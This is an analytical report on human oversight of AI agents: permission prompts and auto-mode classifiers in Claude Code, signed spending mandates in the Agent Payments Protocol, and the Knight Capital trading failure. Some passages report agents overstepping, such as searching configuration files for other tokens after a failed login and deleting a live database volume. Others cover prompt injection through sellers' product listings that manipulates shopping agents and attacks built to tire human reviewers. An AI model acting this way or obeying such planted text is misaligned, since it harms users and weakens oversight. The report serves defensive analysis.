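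## People approving an agent's actions: permission prompts in Claude Code

When fixed rules don't determine whether an action is acceptable, software can ask a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented example because Anthropic has published figures on how users respond to these requests. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the company that sells the product.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find out why a test is failing. The agent reads the project's files without asking, but before it edits a file or runs a command, it shows her the change or command and waits. She can approve it, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, or refuse. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this setup as read-only by default, with exceptions for a few safe commands such as `echo`, which prints text.

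She can't always tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports the paper examines. Similarly, a prompt for the PocketOS deletion might have shown Crane a request with a volume's identifier, but probably not that the volume held his live database.

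### Between every step and none

Claude Code has several *permission modes*, which set what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's documentation describes these main ones:

| Mode | What runs without asking the developer |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and a few safe commands |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder |
| Plan | Reading and exploring, but no edits until she approves a plan |
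| Auto | Most actions that a second model judges acceptable |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

A user can add her own rules to allow, block or ask about particular commands. Blocking rules apply in every mode. It is easy to make an allowing rule too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

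A sandbox also reduces the number of permission prompts. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary because an agent with open network access could send out any secret keys it had read, and one that could change any file could remove the network limit. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. It doesn't give the period or the number of users, and the figure doesn't measure accidents.

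### How users respond

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, while the August 2026 announcement gives 97%. Neither source states the period or sample size, so the difference may not mean that users became less careful.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 to early 2026, by users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

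Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A *turn* lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interruptions show that someone is watching, but not that they would catch a dangerous command in time, which at PocketOS would have meant within nine seconds.

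People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so part of the change may be users finding the setting they preferred. Anthropic acknowledges that the default may have had this effect, and that the results may not apply to other products or to work outside software.

### A hundred minutes a day

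If an agent makes 200 permission requests a day and the developer spends 30 seconds reading each one, she spends 100 minutes a day on them. If a sandbox removed 84% of the requests, the remaining 32 would take 16 minutes. Reading all 200 for five seconds each would take about 17 minutes, but she can't check what a script does in five seconds.

The developer is also trying to finish her own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that designers often overlook this double role of pursuing a goal while judging the safety of each step towards it. Salerno and her colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one of whom complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

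Agents can save developers work and still be demanding to supervise. In a survey of 203 developers, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

### What a 97% approval rate can't show

A careful reviewer will approve nearly everything if nearly everything is harmless. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves, and *f* the share of harmless requests that she refuses. Her approval rate *A* is:

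*A* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *h* × *m*

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and a reviewer refuses 3% of the harmless ones because they are unnecessary or badly timed. Her overall approval rate is 96.1% (0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.10) if she is careful and approves only 10% of the harmful requests, and 96.9% if she is careless and approves 90% of them, so the rates are too close to show which kind of reviewer she is.

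Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people do object when they have something meaningful to read. But a developer may also reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone.

An experiment could separate careful from careless reviewers by mixing requests known to be harmful with ordinary ones. It should also include harmless requests that look unusual, because otherwise someone who refused everything would look like a perfect reviewer. Researchers could randomly vary how many prompts people see before a harmful one to test whether attention declines.

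In an Anthropic experiment, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure. But the testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do damage. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless requests.

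Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't fully explain why testers missed dangerous commands, since they missed about five in six even early on.

Surveys also find that many people approve actions without paying close attention. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. An agent may read a secret file or delete something while writing code that has no flaws.

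Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Because these are self-reports, they don't show that awareness makes people careless, but they do suggest that a company can't rely on a warning to make its staff read prompts.

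### A model in place of the reviewer

Anthropic's response is *auto mode*, in which a model called the classifier screens actions that would otherwise need approval. From 14 August 2026, it was the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

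In the original design, according to Anthropic, Claude Code allows file reads and edits within the project without running the classifier, since the developer can review and reverse the edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If that decision is to block, it evaluates the same information again with more reasoning.

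The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the developer.

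Anthropic designed auto mode to block a behaviour that closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent failed to log in and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

In Anthropic's published tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real dangerous actions, in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

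In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a developer who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to have the project's history overwritten. The classifier has to infer what a vague instruction permits, just as the models that write rules for policy engines do.

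In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. The lower miss rate doesn't necessarily mean the classifier had improved, because the commands in this experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas the 52 earlier cases often depended on what the user had meant.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps keeping manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

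The evidence supports auto mode over approving prompts inattentively, but not over reviewing them carefully. Anthropic makes a similar distinction and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also advised developers to keep using isolated environments. A company that makes auto mode its default therefore still needs to decide which actions a person must review.

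### Customs, Agriculture and consent fatigue

In August 2026 NIST compared agents that ask for approval too often with "MFA bombing", in which a thief who has someone's password sends repeated login requests to the owner's phone until the owner approves one. An agent's frequent requests can also get people into the habit of approving without reading, even when there is no attacker. NIST adds that such approvals undermine accountability, which is one of the main reasons to ask for approval. The log will record who approved a payment even if that person never read the request.

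An attacker could also exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

At a conference in Washington on 21 October, two US officials disagreed about human involvement in the work of AI tools (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said a person has "always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep someone involved at every step, given staff cutbacks and limited support from contractors. He would let the tools do the work and report back, while restricting their privileges and monitoring them continuously.

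NIST's warning supports Rojas's conclusion, though for a different reason. More staff would ease the shortage he describes, but the new staff could also stop reading the requests. Phogat's position is easier to defend if being in the loop means making the important decisions. A customs officer could decide whether to hold a shipment, for example, without approving each database search an agent runs beforehand.

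Rojas's alternative also has a weakness, because monitoring may detect harm only after it has happened, as in the Drift case. Restricted privileges have to limit what an agent can do before monitoring detects a problem.

### Fewer questions, or a second reader

One remedy is to approve a plan once. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" for agents as a way to reduce consent fatigue, and Claude Code's plan mode works similarly. A plan is easier to judge than 50 separate commands because it shows what the commands are for. But a plan can't cover everything an agent discovers. Even if Crane had approved a sensible plan for the PocketOS task, the agent could still have decided to delete a volume.

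Approving a plan therefore protects the developer only if something keeps the agent to the plan or makes it ask again when it departs from it. In Claude Code, when a developer approves a plan and continues in auto mode, much of this enforcement is left to the classifier. Many developers seem to want further checks. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

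Another remedy is to ask only about actions that are costly or can't be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a similar proposal from Microsoft, which told a US government consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. This could remove most prompts. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude made these classifications, and the share could be much higher for an agent that sends payments or emails all day.

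*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to approve fewer actions can be safer. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, four of them harmful and spread evenly. If the reviewer catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 and 5% afterwards, she stops an average of 0.17 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.32 harmful requests a day. If a filter instead shows her only the 20 riskiest requests, including three of the harmful ones, she stops an average of 3 × 0.17 = 0.51. The fourth goes through unseen, but she still stops more overall. The paper's own results come from modelling rather than tests on people.

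Fewer prompts don't always lead to better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some decided whether to approve each action, some had a model review the actions, and some set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

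The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the people who set them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points fewer than the model. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. A day of 18 actions is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't contradict the modelling. It shows that people may approve an unwanted action even when they have few actions to consider.

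Choosing which actions need approval is also difficult. An agent that decides for itself when to ask won't ask about a deletion it wrongly believes is harmless, which may have been the mistake at PocketOS. Where possible, fixed rules or the receiving system should determine which actions need approval. Making an action reversible, as Railway did with deletions, removes some of the need to ask.

Requiring a second person to approve actions is the most labor-intensive remedy. Amazon did this for production access after the Kiro incident, and half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported extra human review for high-risk changes. If two people each had a 13.6% chance of catching a dangerous command and decided independently, at least one would catch it 1 − 0.864² = 25% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, the figure would be 96%. The second person may assume that the first has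 checked, which would lower both figures.

A second reviewer would also raise the total review time for 200 requests from 100 minutes to 200. The extra time makes sense for a few serious decisions, such as paying a new supplier, if each reviewer sees the evidence rather than just the other's approval. The wholesaler's treasurer and a colleague could each check the new bank details by calling a known number, and neither needs to approve the agent's reading of an invoice.

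### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for problems, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. The system's design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

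The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. A supervisor who understands the system and can stop it may meet the requirement. Clicking through 200 prompts a day may not be effective oversight. However, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where this double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

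High-risk systems include those for certain uses in recruitment, credit and border control, and some safety components of regulated products. An ordinary coding agent or the wholesaler's finance agent would probably not be high-risk, but an HR agent that decided on promotions could be. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

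## Signed limits on what an agent may buy: the Agent Payments Protocol

Unlike a developer who approves an agent's commands at the same computer, a person who sends an agent to buy something never meets the shop. The shop therefore needs evidence of that person's consent that it can check for itself.

### What a card payment proves

When someone types a card number and security code into a website, the bank learns only that the buyer has those details. Many banks therefore ask the cardholder to confirm the payment in an app, with a fingerprint or a code. European rules also tie that confirmation to the amount and the payee. The bank then has good evidence that its customer agreed to pay that amount to that shop. The shop keeps its own record of the goods, and everyone assumes that the person who paid also chose them.

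That assumption fails when an agent fills the basket and pays with a stored card. The card is valid and the order looks normal, but neither the bank nor the shop has a record of the cardholder approving these goods at this price. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists three resulting uncertainties: whether the user authorised the purchase, whether the order reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if it goes wrong.

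### Open and closed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, working with over 60 other companies, according to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*. The protocol sets rules for signed statements, called *mandates*, that an agent shows to the other parties in a purchase. The launch version had an Intent Mandate for what the user wanted, a Cart Mandate for the basket and a Payment Mandate for the money.

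Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has two types of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and a Payment Mandate covers the money, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits before anyone has chosen a basket, much as the Intent Mandate did. A closed mandate authorises one exact basket or payment, so the closed Checkout Mandate replaces the Cart Mandate.

The user gives consent on a *trusted surface*, a screen that must run on ordinary software rather than a language model. A *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, releases a payment token after checking the Payment Mandate.

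| Document | Who prepares it | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate: permitted sellers and goods | Shopping agent | User, through the trusted surface | Seller |
| Open Payment Mandate: limits on the money | Shopping agent | User, through the trusted surface | Credential provider, seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Basket with final prices | Seller | Seller | Seller, against the closed Checkout Mandate |
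| Closed Checkout Mandate: this basket | Shopping agent | User if present, otherwise the agent | Seller |
| Closed Payment Mandate: this payment | Shopping agent | User if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network |

Both closed mandates contain a *hash* of the seller's signed basket, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the basket changes. A payment approved for one basket therefore fails if someone attaches it to another.

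A user who is present sees the final basket and approves both closed mandates, while a user who will be away approves open mandates in advance. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the closed mandates with the matching private key. As with DPoP, someone who steals a copy of an open mandate cannot use it without the private key.

The "user's signature" can come from a key that does not belong to the user. In one arrangement, it comes from a credential that a bank or another outside issuer gave her. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key to vouch that she consented. The seller and the credential provider then have to trust the same company that built the agent they are guarding against.

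The agent also drafts its own limits. The user can refuse the draft, but she has to notice what is wrong or missing.

### Five hundred dollars before Friday

Suppose an office manager tells an agent on Monday to spend up to $500 on supplies from approved sellers before Friday. The agent turns this into limits, and she approves them on her phone. AP2 has a type of limit for each part of the instruction:

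| Instruction | Limit in the mandate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| No order over $500 | `payment.amount_range` | Credential provider |
| No more than $500 in total | `payment.budget`, with a rule allowing repeat orders | Credential provider, using a running total |
| Approved sellers | `checkout.allowed_merchants` and `payment.allowed_payees` | Seller and credential provider |
| Before Friday | `payment.execution_date`, plus an expiry time | Credential provider |
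| Supplies | `checkout.line_items`, a list of product codes and quantities | Seller |

On Tuesday the agent fills a basket with $480 of paper and toner at an approved shop. The shop signs the basket, and the agent signs the two closed mandates. The credential provider confirms that the total is within the limits and releases a token for this purchase. The shop compares the basket with the Checkout Mandate, its processor takes the payment, and both issue signed receipts.

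The credential provider refuses to release a token for a $520 order because it exceeds the cap. The agent can't change the cap without invalidating the signature, but it can go back to the manager, who may approve the order herself.

Suppose an agent places two $300 orders. Each is under $500, so checking the signatures and the per-order cap won't reveal a problem. If the mandate doesn't allow repeat orders, AP2 forbids the agent's own software from using it again unless the first order was rejected. AP2 allows the credential provider to refuse a second use but doesn't require it to, so the protection could depend on the agent's software. If the mandate sets a $500 budget, the credential provider adds up earlier payments and refuses the second order because the total would be $600.

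The running total is harder to keep than a cap. If both orders arrive in the same second, the provider must set aside the first $300 before checking the second order, or both will pass. If the manager allowed two cards from different providers, each provider might see only one of the $300 orders. The documentation requires a running total but doesn't describe how two providers would share one.

Suppose the agent spends $480 on an office chair instead of supplies. If the mandate lists product codes for paper and toner, the shop has to reject the basket. If it names only the approved sellers, every check passes, because ordinary software can't test whether a chair counts as "supplies". Product codes don't help either if the manager listed toner for a printer the office no longer owns. In the last two cases, someone has to look at the basket or return the goods.

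Product lists also make the agent less useful. Every basket has to match the whole list, and AP2 doesn't yet support splitting a list between orders, so the agent can't buy the paper from one shop and the toner from another under the same list.

The seller checks the goods, but it also gains from the sale. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the wider shopping process, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. A seller that ignores the product list leaves evidence against itself, but this helps the manager only if she complains.

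A developer can also enter the limits incorrectly. The documentation defines the per-order maximum as a whole number of cents, then gives 100.50 as an example. Its budget example is 1000.00, apparently in dollars. If a developer enters a $500 budget as 50000 and the credential provider reads that as dollars, the agent can spend $50,000.

If the manager changes her mind on Wednesday, she may not be able to cancel the mandate through the shopping agent, because AP2 recommends but does not require that the agent give her a way to manage active mandates. AP2 also recommends giving mandates the shortest practical expiry time. Her surest remedy may be to ask the card issuer to block the card, which would also stop her other purchases with it.

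### Honest signatures on a bad purchase

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they tell implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The mandates are meant to limit the damage a compromised agent can do, so security researchers have concentrated on what can go wrong before anyone signs one.

An early test, *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), found that AP2 protects the execution of a purchase but does not constrain how the agent makes its decisions. It used the launch version and a single shopping task. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger set of attacks, all using text that a dishonest seller could put in a product listing. Their main results are for the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default:

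| What the seller's text made the agent do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment methods | 90% |
| Build a basket that differs from what the user was shown | 56% |
| Choose a dearer product because of a claim about stock or a product's successor | 73.3% |

The lookup attack exposes labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242" rather than full card numbers. It happens before a basket exists, so there is no mandate yet to prevent it.

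The false claim about stock is the most difficult attack for the office manager. A listing might claim that the $30 toner has been discontinued and that a $60 one replaces it. The text contains no instructions that a model could flag as suspicious, and the basket accurately shows the $60 toner. The attack worked on all 17 Google models tested. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other companies, so a model can apparently be trained to resist it, but a buyer can't easily tell which models do.

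Louck and colleagues also found that the sample agent for purchases with the user present left the list of limits empty, and the software treated an empty list as having no violations. AP2 refuses a purchase if a checker finds a limit it doesn't recognise, but it doesn't restrict anything for which no limit is set. This matters less when the user reads the final basket, but if she approves it from habit, nothing else in that sample limits the purchase.

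Their proposed defence ties each payment lookup to the session that requested it and each line of the basket to the listing the agent saw. In their tests, it blocked the first two attacks without stopping any legitimate purchases. For the more expensive toner, it can only ask the user to confirm spending that her request didn't cover. If she has already agreed to $500, she presumably won't be asked to confirm $60.

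*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol and rates eight as high-risk. One of the demonstrated attacks loosens the limits before the user approves them. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The seller claims in its catalogue that checkout may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be settled later. The agent drafts a mandate that allows $80 and names no payee. A second agent is supposed to warn the user about differences between the request and the mandate, but an update to its prompt has made it more lenient. The user accepts the explanation and approves the mandate, and the seller charges $80 for the $50 camera.

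Every signature in that purchase is valid. The researchers recommend keeping the warning rule in ordinary software, preventing a seller's text from raising a spending limit, and having the trusted surface show the exact maximum and a clear notice when any seller could be paid. They also point out that a mandate may name only a marketplace, which hides the smaller seller that supplies the goods and sets the terms. An office that approves a marketplace may therefore have approved thousands of sellers it doesn't know.

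Aviv and colleagues measured the attack rates on a test system they built because no complete public deployment was available. The rates therefore don't measure actual fraud, and there was no record of real-world losses to compare with ordinary card fraud. Most published adoption figures are partner counts or forecasts. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* cites an analysts' estimate that shopping by agents could be worth $5 trillion a year by 2030, but that isn't evidence that anyone is using AP2 now.

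### What the card networks check

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, has an agent sign its requests so that a shop can tell that Visa recognises the agent. AP2 mostly leaves recognising agents to others and checks whether a purchase is within the user's limits. The two checks complement each other, since a recognised agent can still buy the wrong thing.

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work with AP2. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes Verifiable Intent as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user authorised. Louck and colleagues class it as evidence for disputes rather than a way to prevent a bad purchase.

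Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) lists the areas of work as users' instructions, the identity of agents and delegated purchases. Neither this work nor AP2 settles who bears a loss. AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to give card networks evidence for their own liability rules, but the protocol leaves open how long the parties must keep that evidence and how a customer can obtain it. Even if every signature is valid, the office manager could still have to dispute with her bank who pays for the chair.

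### Who is bound when an agent overspends

Agency law deals with people who act for others. Suppose a human clerk orders the supplies. The company is bound by orders it authorized her to place (*actual authority*). It may also be bound by orders it forbade if its own conduct led the seller to reasonably believe she could place them (*apparent authority*). If the company has paid for her larger orders before and never told the seller about the new $500 limit, a $520 order probably binds it. The company can then claim against the clerk for disobeying.

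If the seller knew about the limit, the company normally isn't bound by the $520 order. It can still accept the order afterwards (*ratification*), for instance by knowingly keeping and using the goods.

These rules, applied to the agent's orders, would often put the loss on the company rather than an innocent seller. If two shops each receive a $300 order, the second has no way of knowing about the first. A shop that sells a chair under a mandate allowing any goods is acting within the terms it was given.

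Signed limits should help the company, because a seller who has seen a limit can't reasonably believe the agent has no such limit. But AP2 normally shows the seller only the limits on goods and sellers, and sends the spending cap to the credential provider and payment processor. This protects the buyer's privacy and keeps the seller from raising its price to the cap. However, if the credential provider's check fails and a $520 payment goes through, the seller can truthfully say it never saw the $500 limit.

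Many legal scholars doubt that agency law applies directly to software. Both sides must agree to an agency relationship, and the agent owes the principal loyalty and obedience. A program can't agree to anything or owe a duty, and the company can't sue it for the extra $20. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

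On that view, no agent has exceeded its authority, and the order is the company's own. This works well for a program that reorders paper when stock runs low, because someone chose the rule. It is harsher on the company when nobody chose the purchase and the model inferred it from a shop's listing. Courts could still borrow the reasoning behind apparent authority and ask what the seller could reasonably believe from the mandate it saw. A seller who wrote the false claim about the toner would have a weak case under that test and under the ordinary law on misrepresentation.

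US credit-card law has a similar problem. It generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if another *person* uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. A shopping agent isn't a person, and its user did give it some authority, so it is unclear whether an agent's overspending counts as unauthorised use or as the cardholder's own bad purchase.

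### When agents both prepare and release a payment

Many finance departments do not let the person who prepares a payment release it. This rule, called *dual control*, applies separation of duties to payments.

AP2 has some of this structure, because the shopping agent prepares the purchase and the credential provider releases the token. But the provider checks only whether the payment is within the limits, whereas a colleague might also ask why the office needs another chair. AP2 also lets one company play every role, so the same business may run both the agent and the provider.

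If the office makes a second agent responsible for releasing payments, one misleading listing may still deceive both agents. They lack the usual financial motive for fraud, but they also lack the fear of dismissal that makes a human colleague careful.

The people who run the agents matter more, because an engineer who can edit both agents' instructions, or use both their keys, can prepare and release a payment alone. The company's records would show two approvals, although one person controlled both. To keep dual control, the company needs different administrators for the two agents, and neither agent should be able to use the other's key.

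The releasing agent should also work from different evidence, such as the employee's original request and the approved price list, and never open the seller's product page. When ordinary software checks the limits, the model only has to judge whether the goods fit the request.

The office manager could also let the agent complete orders under $200 by itself and require her approval of the final basket for larger orders. She would then see the $480 chair on her phone before the purchase went through. She would still need the $500 budget, because the agent could split a large order into small ones and complete them without her approval.

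## Limits on automated trading: Knight Capital and the US market access rule

US stockbrokers had to put automatic limits on software that spends money long before anyone used AI agents to make purchases. Trading programs commit large sums without a person approving each order, and since 2011 brokers have had to check those orders before they reach an exchange. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million after a faulty software update.

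The order router that failed was conventional software, not an AI agent. It had no language model and followed its code exactly, so the case doesn't show how an agent would choose its actions. The case is useful because the router had broad access and worked faster than people could follow, and Knight already had a legal duty to limit it.

### The eighth server

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

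The router received customers' orders (*parent orders*) and split them into smaller *child orders* for exchanges and other trading venues. For example, it might fill a parent order for 1,000 shares with ten child orders for 100 each, then stop.

Power Peg, an old function of Knight's router, once counted completed shares and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was full.

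In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the *flag*, a yes-or-no setting, that used to activate Power Peg. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. The same flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

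At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read such messages, and nobody acted on them.

After the opening, the eighth server processed 212 parent orders with Power Peg and sent millions of child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't pass this information to the router. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

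In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them, and in the other 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

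Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### What the market access rule requires

Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that give customers this access, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

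A broker must have controls designed to block any order that would take a customer past a pre-set credit limit, or the broker itself past a pre-set capital limit. In a simple version, *H* is the value of the positions already held, *O* the value of orders sent but not yet filled, *n* the new order and *L* the limit. The software accepts the order only if:

*H* + *O* + *n* ≤ *L*

Suppose a firm has a limit of $10 million, holds $7 million of shares and has $2 million of orders waiting. A new order for $1.5 million would bring the total to $10.5 million, so the software rejects it. If the software did not count the waiting orders, it would calculate $8.5 million and let the order through. Knight's position limits for its trading groups had this gap. Real systems also need a rule for how far sales offset purchases.

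The broker must also block orders with a plainly wrong price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The checks must cover bursts of orders as well as single ones, which matters because each child order from Knight's router could have looked normal by itself.

The broker has to control these checks itself so that customers can't switch them off, though it may use tools from an independent supplier. The National Law Review describes a narrow exception in SEC staff guidance, which lets a broker hand specific regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, is better placed to carry them out and isn't trading for its own account. Even then, Mondaq notes, the first broker keeps overall responsibility for the system. AP2 is looser, because the company that supplies a shopping agent may also run the checks on it. But the market access rule has a similar weakness when the faulty software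 belongs to the broker, because the same firm then runs both the software and the checks.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The broker must also keep a written description of the controls, which SEC examiners can read. According to the *Market Access Rule* guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokers, periodic tests of the controls form the basis for the certification.

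### The duties Knight failed

The rule had applied to Knight since July 2011, with some requirements following that November. The SEC found these failures:

| Duty | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block erroneous orders just before they reach the market | Checks before the router, but no adequate ones on what came out of it |
| Block orders that exceed the firm's capital limit | No firm-wide limit that could stop orders automatically |
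| Manage software changes and incidents | No second check of the installation, no rule for testing old code and no procedure for emergencies |
| Keep a written description of the controls | An incomplete document with some errors |
| Review whether the controls work | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in the router |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did |

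Knight also broke rules on short selling, because the router sold shares that Knight had not borrowed or arranged to borrow.

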